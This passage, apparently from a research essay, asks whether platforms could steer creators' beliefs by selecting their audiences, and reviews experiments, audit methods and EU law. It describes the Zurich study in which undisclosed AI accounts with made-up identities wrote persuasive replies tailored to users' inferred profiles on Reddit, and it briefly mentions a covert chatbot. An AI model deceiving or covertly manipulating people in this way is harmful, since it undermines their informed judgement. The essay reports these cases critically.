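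An Indian experiment is closer to the sceptics' results. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced personalised recommendations with random posts for about two million users of an app similar to TikTok, and compared them with six million others. Users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, meaning abusive political posts aimed at Muslims, and spent 35% less time on the app. But they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and the most affected users moved to other apps. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes were the same in both groups, and Kalra could rule out changes of about 5 percentage points. Some of the shifts on X were roughly that size, but they appeared only when people began using the algorithm, so the two results are compatible.

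### Why did none of them change who answers a post?

All of these researchers changed what people read, but none set out to change who read and answered those people's posts, which is much harder. A browser extension can rearrange Mara's own feed, but to change who sees her posts, a researcher would need control over the feeds of everyone who might see them, and usually only the platform has that.

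Working with a platform is not enough to test how audience feedback affects creators if the experiment treats only a small sample of users. The two million people in the Indian experiment were about 1% of the app's users, so roughly 99% of a creator's viewers were outside it, and Kalra notes that creators' incentives did not change. The experiment by Chmel and colleagues also left participants' own audiences alone, because it changed only whom they followed.

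Two of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested are a partial exception. They reordered comments as well as posts, so they may have changed which replies some participants saw first under their own posts. The results don't separate any effect of this from the rankings' other effects. The researchers say their design cannot estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, and that the effect on creators' incentives might matter even more than users' influence on one another.

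Reactions to what people post could change their beliefs more than reading other posts does. A reply is addressed to Mara and concerns something she chose to say, whereas participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues scrolled past an average of 158 posts a day. But most people receive few reactions. The typical user in Twitter's 2021 boosting experiment got eight in two weeks, which would give a platform few to select from. So steering through reactions is mostly a risk for people who already have an audience.

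If selected reactions change beliefs about as much as selected reading does, a few months of them might shift the average creator's private beliefs by up to about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is a guess from related evidence, and some people would surely move more than the average. The Leipzig experiment could not have reliably detected an average shift that small. The effect on what creators publish could be much larger, and it would reach their followers whether or not the creators believed what they published.

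### What would weaken or strengthen steering?

Mara also hears from friends, customers and readers on other platforms. In the first example, 30% of her possible readers disliked heat pumps but 79% of her comments came from people who did. Suppose a share w of her impression of public opinion comes from that platform, and the rest comes from people who are typical of the public:

perceived share of critics = w × 79% + (1 − w) × 30%

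If w is 0.9, she thinks 74% of people dislike heat pumps. If w is 0.3, she thinks 45% do, which is still too high but no longer a majority. Both values of w are invented. Other platforms do less to correct her estimate if their ranking systems also favour posts that start arguments, because their feedback is then biased in much the same way.

Suspicion also protects people, but they have to notice something first. Participants with the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than the others did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A rearranged feed seems harder to detect. About three-quarters of participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment said the extension had not affected their experience on X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Creators probably watch their figures more closely than readers watch their feeds. But a creator who blames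 the algorithm for every bad reception will also dismiss honest criticism.

Depending on one platform for income makes a creator easier to steer, mainly by removing the option to leave. Indian users who disliked the random feed could open another app. Mara can't take her 200,000 subscribers to another platform, and if critical posts pay her rent, she has a reason to keep writing them even when she suspects the platform chose their audience. That pressure first affects what she publishes rather than what she believes.

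Years of repetition might add less than Chollet supposed. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week and found no clear sign that the effect was growing. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users finish adjusting to a new algorithm in about three months. Both observations fit the idea that a fading effect levels off.

However, a creator's surroundings can keep changing. Users of X kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to, and a steered creator would presumably keep many of the followers she gained. After several years, Mara's subscribers, collaborators and online friends could all be people who arrived because of one kind of post. Even if the platform then stopped interfering, her audience would keep pushing her in the same direction.

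### The closest precedents

Companies have boosted chosen creators, and outsiders have given creators money, fake followers and replies. There is no well-documented case of anyone selecting a person's audience to change that person's beliefs.

TikTok has boosted videos by hand. Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes in January 2023 that staff at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could "heat" a video, pushing it into people's feeds until it reached a set number of views. Heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of daily views, according to an internal document. TikTok confirmed that it promoted some videos and said this introduced users to celebrities and new creators. Forbes also reported that staff used heating to attract influencers and brands, and that some misused it to promote the accounts of people they knew.

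Heating changed how many people saw a video, and therefore the figures its creator saw. A creator who did not know about it could easily have taken the views as a sign of how much people liked the video and made more like it. Forbes did not report whether any creators did this, or what they believed before and afterwards.

In February 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer that engineers at X had multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000, after his post about the Super Bowl received fewer views than President Biden's. Musk dismissed the report as bogus. If it is accurate, a platform can change one particular person's audience within a day or so. But it is a poor example of steering, because Musk knew about the boost and wanted it. Nobody measured any effect on his beliefs. He also seems to have blamed the system for disappointing figures, and similar suspicion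 would protect other creators from steering.

Most people who buy followers know that the followers are fake, so bought engagement usually deceives the public rather than the creator. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Devumi, an American company, had sold more than 200 million Twitter followers using at least 3.5 million automated accounts. Its customers included political commentators. Some customers said that an employee or agent had placed the order. Creators in that position could have mistaken the new followers for real support, but the newspaper did not test what they believed.

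Sponsors can also hide where a creator's money comes from. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly putting nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that paid American commentators for videos. The indictment alleges that the company used an invented investor to mislead two of the commentators about the source of the money. The company also paid Dave Rubin, whose supposed audience capture many people have debated, and he said he had known nothing about the scheme. The scheme affected creators' income but may not have changed anyone's views, because a sponsor can pick people who already say what it wants to hear. No one compared the commentators' private views before and after the payments.

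Only the Zurich experiment directly manipulated the replies people received to opinions they had posted. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

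*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. Some replies used only the post itself. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had previously succeeded in the forum. The accounts usually waited about 15 minutes before replying, and the researchers report that no user said they suspected the comments came from an AI.

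They measured success in deltas, a symbol that posters on the forum award to a comment that has changed their view.

| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Human commenters | 3% |

The profile hardly helped, which suggests that a good argument mattered more than personal data. The gap between AI and people is large, but the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, leaving only 478 of the 1,061 posts they had answered. If people who found the replies unconvincing or irritating were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's reported success rate is too high.

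*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, examines how the accounts used identity as well as rhetoric to persuade. It lists made-up identities among the objections from users and moderators. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and that the university said it would not publish the results.

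The AI accounts added replies but did not control which people answered, and they tried to persuade posters by disagreeing with them rather than rewarding them. A delta is also a public statement on a forum where admitting a change of mind is the point of taking part. Some posters may have awarded one out of politeness, or for a clever argument they soon forgot. The team's summary reports no private measure of belief, so we can't tell from it how many posters still held their new opinion a week later.

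## How could an audit detect it?

Outsiders can rarely see who received a post, so the lack of documented cases doesn't show that platforms never steer creators. To detect steering, an audit (a systematic test of what a system does) would have to compare the people who received a creator's posts with those who could have received them.

### The pattern to look for

Suppose a platform wants Mara to praise heat pumps. The hypothesis to test is that people who agree with her are over-represented among the viewers of her favourable posts and under-represented among the viewers of her critical ones. For each post, an auditor would need to know:

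- who could have received it
- who received it
- who reacted, and how
- what Mara saw, including the totals, the order of the comments and any AI summary

An auditor can detect audience selection by comparing the people who received the post with those who could have received it, and can detect any later distortion by comparing all the reactions with the ones Mara saw. In the earlier example, her post got 60 friendly comments and 40 hostile ones, and the first ten she read were all hostile. A random order would produce that about once in 20,000 threads, so a single thread could rule out chance, but not an ordinary rule such as putting the comments with the most replies first.

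The auditor also has to know what viewers thought of heat pumps before they saw the post. Their reactions to it are a poor substitute, since most viewers don't react and the post may have changed the minds of some who did.

Meta already makes a similar comparison for housing advertisements. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over alleged discrimination, the company must keep the people who see an ad similar in gender and race to its eligible audience. That audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain the measure:

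variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men get 40% of the views and women get 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta has to keep the gender variance within 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. The eligible shares give more weight to people who see more ads, because they have more chances to see any particular ad.

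An auditor could use the same records for Mara, with people who agree and disagree with a post in place of men and women. But the formula drops the sign of the difference, so a platform that over-represents her supporters by 20 points gets the same score as one that under-represents them by 20. The auditor would have to keep the sign. The auditor would also do better to count people than views, because a platform can lower the variance by showing an ad to the same users repeatedly, as Imana and colleagues point out.

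### Steering or ordinary ranking?

Feed algorithms show a post to people who are likely to respond to it, and those are often people who agree with it. Mara's audience could therefore be skewed even if no one is steering her.

Such skews are common in Meta's advertising tests. When an advertiser compares two versions of a campaign, Meta divides users into groups at random, but its software then picks who sees the ad within each group. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 of these tests in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. They compared the two audiences on traits such as age and on Meta's own numerical profile of each user, and 22% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. Only 0.16% did in 3,204 tests that compared users who could see an ad with a random group from whom Meta withheld it. The researchers, several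 of whom work for Meta, say the skew in the first kind of test is intentional, because it reflects how the ads would perform in ordinary use.

But steering should leave a different pattern from ranking by interest. A feed that ranks by interest would send Mara's favourable posts to enthusiasts and her critical posts to sceptics, so people who agree with the post would be over-represented both times. Suppose 70% of her eligible readers like heat pumps and 30% dislike them. The table shows what share of viewers would agree with each kind of post, with the difference from a lottery in brackets. The last column is the difference for praise minus the difference for criticism.

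| How the platform picks viewers | Agree with praise | Agree with criticism | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| By interest | 90% (+20) | 50% (+20) | 0 |
| To steer her towards praise | 90% (+20) | 10% (−20) | +40 |
| By likely replies, if sceptics reply most | 40% (−30) | 60% (+30) | −60 |

The bottom row matches the earlier feed that sent Mara's post to 600 critics out of 1,000 viewers. The result looks like steering towards criticism, though nobody intended it. The test therefore detects a push in one direction, whatever the cause. To learn more about the cause, an auditor could check whether supporters and critics with the same predicted engagement were equally likely to receive a post. If they weren't, something besides predicted engagement was affecting delivery. If they were, the push could still come from the predictions, since a feed can learn to change people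 without being designed to.

A platform could get the lottery figures by filling a small share of places in people's feeds at random from the posts each person was eligible to see. The people who received Mara's posts this way would show how many eligible readers agree with her, and their reactions would show how a typical group responds. If 5% of the 1,000 people who receive each post came from the lottery, eight posts would provide 400 such recipients.

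Twitter once had a rough equivalent of a lottery. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used this group as a baseline for politicians' reach in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. A chronological feed is less useful for Mara than a lottery, because it contains only posts that the accounts a person follows write or share, and it favours people who are online when she posts. Ranking also affected the chronological group indirectly, through what other users shared with them, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate ranking's effect.

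### How many viewers would it take?

Suppose a lottery would give both kinds of post an audience in which 50% agree. The platform instead gives Mara's favourable posts an audience in which 60% agree and leaves her critical posts at 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, an auditor needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

viewers for each kind of post. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

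The 385 is a minimum. If the auditor also has to estimate the two lottery shares from samples, each of the four groups needs about 780 people. Mistakes about viewers' opinions also raise the number. If software guesses opinions from old posts and gets one in five wrong, a real difference of 10 points is measured as 6, and the 385 rises to about 1,080.

Clustering is a bigger problem. The viewers of one post resemble each other, perhaps because it spread through a group of people who restore old houses. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by

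1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of viewers sampled per post and ρ is how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 50 viewers per post and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the auditor needs about 1,330 viewers, or 27 posts of each kind. Sampling 1,000 viewers per post only reduces this to 20 posts. Mara may never write 20 critical posts, especially if the steering works and she gives them up.

An auditor could check many creators at once, but testing 10,000 of them at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms even if the platform weren't steering anyone. Dividing the threshold by 10,000 solves this problem with a moderate increase in the sample size needed for each test, from 385 to about 1,430.

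### Why the average can look neutral

If a platform steers 50 creators towards praising heat pumps and 50 towards criticising them, all equally strongly, the average gap across the 100 creators is zero. Chen and Zaman's simulated shadow banning could also look neutral in a simple count of whom it affected. An auditor should therefore test both whether the average gap differs from zero and whether the gaps vary between creators more than chance would explain.

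*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of variation in what X showed to readers. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts controlled by GPT-4o for 24 days around the 2024 US election. Each account followed one of 14 invented personas. The researchers changed the age, gender or location that X could detect while keeping the persona's instructions the same. Averaged over all the personas, none of these changes had a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. But 26 of the 252 effects on individual personas were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance, and they pointed in different directions. Each combination of persona and condition had only 20 accounts, so the researchers call this analysis exploratory and rely on joint tests of all the effects rather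 than on any single one.

The results on Twitter also depended on whether the audit measured parties or individual politicians. Huszár and colleagues found that ranking favoured the main right-wing party over the main left-wing one in six of seven countries when they measured each party's combined reach, but party made no detectable difference when they measured politicians individually. Ranking gave some politicians five times the audience they would have had on a chronological feed, and gave others a smaller audience than they would have had.

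Outsiders can sometimes spot unusual treatment of one famous person. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared ranked and chronological Twitter feeds author by author and found that ranking boosted Elon Musk far more than anyone else. That fits the report that engineers had multiplied his scores. But the comparison counts how many of his posts appeared in people's feeds, and auditors looking for steering also need to know whether those people agreed with him.

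### What can each method see?

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Which posts reach invented readers with known opinions | The creator's real audience |
| Donated data | Volunteers' real feeds, and what a creator saw | Everyone who didn't volunteer |
| Browser extensions | How people respond to a controlled change | How the platform chooses an audience |
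| Outside audits of rankings | Positions, votes and comments | Who received the post |
| Internal logs | Who could have received it, who did and who reacted | Private opinions |

With test accounts, an auditor would not have to guess viewers' opinions. The auditor could set up some accounts as enthusiasts and others as sceptics, have them all follow Mara and record which of her posts reached each group. The accounts run by Morosini and colleagues only read, liked and followed. Accounts that posted could test the creator's side directly, but real people would read and answer their posts, and the researchers say this would need much more careful ethical review.

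Donated data comes from real people, but usually from too few of them. If one user in 1,000 donates their feed, a post that reaches 1,000 people will reach about one donor, so the auditor would need about 385 posts of each kind. Mara's own donation would be more useful, because it could include every comment and total she saw.

Public data is easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) recorded hourly plays, likes, comments, shares and saves for accounts on opposing sides of three political topics. An auditor would need TikTok's logs to tell whether a low count came from limited distribution or a lack of interest. Chan and colleagues needed no test accounts to audit Reddit's r/popular, because everyone saw the posts in the same order, but they could not identify who was viewing them.

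Browser extensions are better for testing how reactions affect people. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses an extension that replaces the text, comments and vote counts on a real Reddit page in the participant's browser. It also keeps the participant's votes and comments from reaching Reddit. In a test with 219 people, those who saw altered posts were no more likely to think something was wrong than those who saw real ones, even when the researchers had warned them. However, the test could rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more. Researchers could adapt the tool to show creators a friendly or hostile selection of comments under their own posts. That would measure the effect of a skewed audience but wouldn't show whether Reddit had ever produced one.

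Internal logs come closest to giving a full answer, but an auditor has to trust that they are accurate. Meta proposes and pays the outside reviewer of its housing ads, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, the reviewer receives totals for each ad and recalculates the variance. According to Imana and colleagues, the reviewer has little ability to check the totals. They suggest running test ads as an independent check, and test accounts could provide a similar check for Mara's posts.

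### Adapting a test designed for feeds

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) describes an audit for rules that require a platform to treat two cases alike. One such rule might be that left-wing and right-wing users should get similar medical advice about COVID-19. The auditor runs the filtering software on two invented users who differ only in their politics and compares their feeds. The platform fails if the feeds differ by more than chance would explain.

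In the simplest case, each feed has m posts and the auditor measures the share on one side of an issue, θ in one feed and θ′ in the other. The platform fails if

(θ − θ′)² / (θ(1 − θ)) ≥ 2 × 3.84 / m

The constant 3.84 limits false accusations to about 5%. If the shares are 60% and 50%, the left side is about 0.042. The right side is 0.077 for feeds of 100 posts, so the platform passes, but it drops to 0.019 for feeds of 400, so the platform fails.

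The auditor needs no information about real users or how they make decisions. Cen and Shah show that, under certain conditions, their test compares how the two feeds would affect the "most gullible user", the reader most influenced by posts. If the feeds are so similar that even this reader would make the same decisions after seeing either one, the choice of feed should not change anyone else's decisions.

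To audit feedback, the auditor would start with two posts instead of two users, one in which Mara praises heat pumps and an equally well-written one in which she criticises them. The auditor has to compare the share of each post's viewers who agree with it, measured against the share who would agree if a lottery chose the viewers. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) goes some way towards this by comparing a platform's feed with a baseline feed. Requiring the two posts' audiences to match would be a mistake, because a platform that showed everything to the same 900 enthusiasts and 100 sceptics would pass while steering her.

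Finding out who would receive each post is also harder than producing a feed. The platform would have to build the feed of each user in a sample whose opinions the auditor knows twice, with a different version of the post each time, and report whether the post appeared. Morosini and colleagues note that outsiders can't rerun a live platform with altered inputs. X's published code doesn't solve this, because it omits the production data and the trained model's weights.

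Part of this is possible without exposing individual users. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) proposes a method in which an auditor submits a trial post and a list of people with known traits. The platform scores how relevant the post is to each person and returns the totals with random noise added. For a test of bias in job advertising, the paper calculates that the noise makes the required sample about four times as large, and at most 6.34 times as large. If a factor of four also applied to Mara, the sample would grow from 385 people to about 1,540, but she would not have to write dozens of posts. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) warns that this kind of noise can hide small effects in minorities. The method also assumes that the platform runs the same software for the auditor as for everyone else, and it would miss any steering added after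 the scoring.

The mathematics also needs a correction, because Cen and Shah assume that the posts in a feed are independent, but early reactions to Mara's post help determine who sees it next. An auditor could treat each post as one observation, or look only at its first viewers, whom the platform chose before anyone had reacted.

The auditor would replace the most gullible reader with a creator who takes every reaction at face value. If a platform couldn't steer that creator, it probably couldn't steer Mara. But this audit compares two posts at one moment, while Mara's response to one audience affects her next post and therefore her next audience.

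### Measuring over months

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that safety tests tend to overlook harm that builds up over many interactions that each look acceptable. They call this "trajectory neglect". Their main concern is chatbots, and they use social media as a reason to investigate such harm, not as proof that it occurs. The argument applies well to audience selection, because any post can attract a hostile crowd, so no single hostile audience would look suspicious. They recommend taking a baseline measurement, repeating it over time, and examining individuals as well as averages.

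An auditor can detect a small bias only in a long record. Distinguishing a 52% share of sympathetic viewers from a 50% share takes about 9,800 viewers for each kind of post. At 400 viewers a week for each kind, that means nearly six months of data, and more if the viewers are clustered.

An auditor who only adds up the record can still be misled, even if the record is long. A platform could steer Mara through timing alone, as the AI in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment did, and her totals would still balance. The auditor should therefore also test whether the audience for a post depends on what she has recently written and on whether she is reading the replies. The audit also has to start early, because a platform might stop steering her once she had changed.

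Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests an innocent platform every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the monthly threshold has to be stricter. The platform's software may also change during the audit. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date, so a platform that passes may need another test within months.

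### Has the creator's mind changed?

None of these records contains Mara's private beliefs, so researchers would have to survey creators privately several times, starting before the skew if possible. They would also need a comparison group, ideally chosen at random, whose audiences the platform had not altered.

The surveys should cover what creators think the ranking system rewards, as well as their views on the subject and on their audience. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) includes such questions, such as whether replying to inappropriate comments, deleting them or ignoring them makes an algorithm more likely to show a creator's work to non-followers. If Mara's answers to those questions changed but her other answers didn't, she would have changed her mind about the platform, not about heat pumps.

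Even good surveys could not show whether a skewed audience had changed her beliefs. Answers in the Leipzig experiment varied so much between surveys, even in the control group, that a 10-point change in one creator would be weak evidence of an effect. An audit could show that a platform had skewed one person's audience, but researchers would need to average results across many creators to show that skewed audiences change beliefs.

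The platform must not see the survey answers. If it could link them to accounts, it could measure whether its steering was working much more accurately than it can from posts and clicks.

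## Which safeguards would help?

Even if an auditor found that a platform had skewed Mara's audience, she would still need a way to stop or correct for it. European Union law gives creators some rights when a platform hides their posts, but it doesn't require the platform to tell them who saw an ordinary post. Feeds that readers control would shift some choices from the platform to readers, but not to creators.

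### What EU law requires

The table lists the duties on ranking in the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, using the text agreed in 2022 (from the Council of the European Union). Articles 34 to 40 apply only to designated platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | Would it reveal who saw a creator's post? |
|---|---|
| Give reasons for restricting a post (Article 17) | No |
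| Publish the main ranking criteria (Article 27) | Only in general terms |
| Assess risks and pay for an independent audit every year (Articles 34 and 37) | Possibly, if someone looks for it |
| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | No |
| Keep a public archive of advertisements (Article 39) | Partly, but only for advertisements |
| Give data to regulators and approved researchers (Article 40) | Yes, if they request the right records |

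Suppose X still shows Mara's critical post to 1,000 people but replaces 300 sympathetic readers with 300 hostile ones. Article 17 covers demotion as well as removal, but only when the platform acts because a post is illegal or breaks its terms. Mara's post is legal and within X's terms, so X would owe her no explanation. Leerssen argues more generally in *An end to shadow banning?* that rules on demotion can't cover all of a platform's power over ranking, because platforms also create visibility.

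Article 27 requires X to explain why it suggests posts to readers. X could truthfully answer that it predicts likes and replies, but Mara would learn nothing about her own audience from that. If X secretly ranked posts by their effect on her opinions, it would break the rule by leaving out such an important criterion, but someone would have to discover the omission. If the feed had learned to steer her because steering raised engagement, X might not be breaking the rule.

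Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to covering audience selection. It requires large platforms to assess risks to free expression and public debate, including risks from the design of their ranking systems. Steering thousands of creators would probably count as such a risk, but steering one might not. The platforms also write these assessments themselves. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed the Grok chatbot, although X had built it into the platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", but users later generated thousands of such images with Grok.

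Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

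This ban applies regardless of reach, so it could in principle cover the swap of 300 readers. But Mara would struggle to show significant harm if the only result was that she wrote more kindly about heat pumps. It is also unclear whether a technique that software learned by trial and error counts as "purposefully" manipulative.

### What courts and regulators have done

In 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with about 20,000 followers on X, posted a criticism of a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. X's software wrongly associated the post with such material, and his account disappeared from search suggestions without X telling him. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X should have given him specific reasons without waiting for him to ask, and awarded him $1.87, a share of his subscription fee.

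Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, points out that anyone can test for this kind of restriction by searching for the account. Users whose posts have been ranked lower in other people's feeds have no such test. Leerssen also describes a Belgian case in which a member of the European Parliament used the EU's data protection law to win €27,279 from Meta over hidden restrictions.

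That law may also help creators find out what data a platform holds on them. In April 2026 an Amsterdam appeal court told X to give a privacy activist all the data it held on him or pay €4,000 a day, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). X had handed over only about 10% of it, citing company secrets. A similar request from Mara might reveal labels X had attached to her account. It would be less likely to reveal who received her posts, because those records are also other people's data.

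British creators have less protection. Horten (2024) notes in *Shadow bans* that the UK's Online Safety Act lacks the EU law's procedural safeguards.

Other cases concern what readers see. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to a personalised feed after they had chosen one without profiling. Meta said fixing this would take at least six to twelve months, then did it in about three (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The appeal court upheld the ruling in March 2026 and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only users in the Netherlands.

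The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed in November 2026. It objected that the feed keeps recommending similar videos, which can harm people when the videos are about sadness or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Isola expects the finding to matter for other large platforms with similar feeds (*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026).

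The case closest to audience selection is the Commission's investigation of how X manages the risks of its ranking system, which began in December 2023. In January 2026 the Commission extended it to include X's switch to a Grok-based ranking system, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The Commission opened a separate case on the Grok chatbot the same day, and Vergnolle was still awaiting its outcome in early December. X was also fined €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, and Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July. None of these cases has depended on who made up a creator's audience.

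### Telling creators more

Notices of reduced visibility help when a creator mistakes a platform's restriction for readers' dislike. Suppose X limits the reach of Mara's post, and it gets 150 likes when she expected 200. Without a notice, she may conclude that readers disliked it. Platforms object that explaining every restriction is expensive and helps spammers avoid detection. Leerssen considers these worries mostly theoretical for now, because so many platforms fail to give the reasons they are already required to give.

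A notice may also go to the wrong person. *Shadow banning*, a study by Martínez Elebi and Cortés Roshdestvensky based on interviews in Latin America, describes platforms hiding a user's comments from everyone except that user. If X hid a friendly comment under Mara's post, Article 17 might entitle the commenter to an explanation, but Mara would still see a more hostile thread.

Platforms could also tell creators who received each post. This suggestion is extrapolated from advertising rules, which already require large platforms to publish how many people an advertisement reached and which groups the advertiser targeted. Mara's report might give the share of viewers who follow her, the share who usually read critics of heat pumps, and the same figures for her earlier posts. She could then notice that her critical posts had started reaching a different audience.

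To produce such a report, the platform would have to estimate readers' opinions, which is a privacy problem when the subject is politics or the group is small. Mara could also use the report to please her audience more precisely, which would make audience capture worse.

The random sample of viewers that would help an auditor could also help creators if the platform showed them that sample's reactions separately. This too is an inference. In the first example, 30% of Mara's possible readers disliked heat pumps, but critics wrote 79% of her comments. Of 1,000 randomly chosen viewers, 300 would be critics. If 5% of the critics and 2% of the others commented, she would get 15 hostile comments and 14 friendly ones. The hostile share would fall to 52%, still far above 30%, because critics comment more often.

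To correct the rest of the error, the platform could ask the sampled viewers a short question. If each post reached 50 of them and one in ten answered, Mara would have 100 answers after 20 posts. Her estimate of the critics' share would then have a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percentage points, assuming that critics and others were equally willing to answer. The cost is that some people would see posts they didn't want and questions they hadn't asked for. Mara would also have to trust the platform to draw the sample fairly, so this safeguard depends on an outside audit.

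### Feeds that readers control

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds that any user can adopt. Tens of thousands of these feeds exist. Researchers have used the network to test how well people can design their own feeds.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted. An AI interviewer then asked some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post they would find useful or annoying. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built after the interview to the one built from their first description, 29% preferred the earlier feed and 23% were neutral. People who revised their descriptions without the interviewer were split almost evenly. So people can get a feed they like better, but many need help to say what they want.

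In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan studied how much effort it takes people to control which posts they see, with seven participants in one study and ten in another. Their software let people react to posts, write filters and give topics more or less weight. In the second study, seven of the ten found that the software had inferred the wrong reason for their reaction to a post. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work, and people cared more about being able to see and fix mistakes. But quick reactions created rules that users later had to clean up.

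Pilot is probably easier to audit than the interview system because its language models only suggest rules, and a fixed formula ranks the posts. In the interview system, a language model judges each post against the reader's description, so any political bias in the model could affect who sees Mara's work.

Both studies measured readers' experience, not what happened to the people who wrote the posts. Giving people control over their feeds does not let them choose who responds to their posts. If Mara switched to a chronological feed, X would still choose her audience.

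Her protection would depend on how many of her readers switched. Suppose X gives her an audience in which 60% are critics, while 30% of those who reach her through other feeds are. If a tenth of her viewers use other feeds, the overall share of critics is

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 60% = 57%

If half do, it is 45%. Fabbri asks whether people will use such controls, and in 2025 the Commission was looking for evidence on how often they do.

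Readers' choices can also skew an audience. Suppose 700 of 1,000 eligible readers like heat pumps, and half of those 700 filter out posts that criticise heat pumps. Mara's critical posts could then reach 350 people who like heat pumps and 300 who don't, so those who don't would make up 46% of her audience instead of 30%. She would get a distorted picture of public opinion even though no platform had steered her.

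### What creators can do themselves

The experiments on likes and approval tested none of the precautions below, so the case for each is inferred from how feedback seems to work.

Outside readers are a direct check on a platform's choice of audience. Mara could ask 20 people with old houses what they think of heat pumps. If 30% of such people dislike heat pumps, the chance that most of a random group of 20 would dislike them is less than 2%. But it is hard to find typical people, since friends and subscribers are selected too. Outside readers also can't protect her from persuading herself by writing arguments.

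Posting on several platforms would reduce each one's influence on a creator and make it easier for her to leave any of them, particularly if she has more than one source of income. But it takes time, and the other platforms may skew her audience in the same way.

If a creator hid likes and view counts from herself, she would weaken the reward that the learning rule depends on. She would still see hostile comments, and she would lose useful information about which posts people found clear. The closest evidence is Yu and colleagues' finding that reviews improved when a platform removed its downvote button, but that is quite different from one creator ignoring her own figures. A professional may also be unable to avoid the figures, since sponsors ask for them and she can infer much the same thing from her income.

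Written records can help Mara notice changes in what she believes or remembers that she might otherwise miss. She could privately write down how likely she thinks it is that heat pumps suit most old houses, and why. She should do this before she starts a draft, because the debaters' beliefs shifted while they were still preparing. She could also save a reader's original report before describing it to her audience, since people sometimes remember their own retelling instead of the original.

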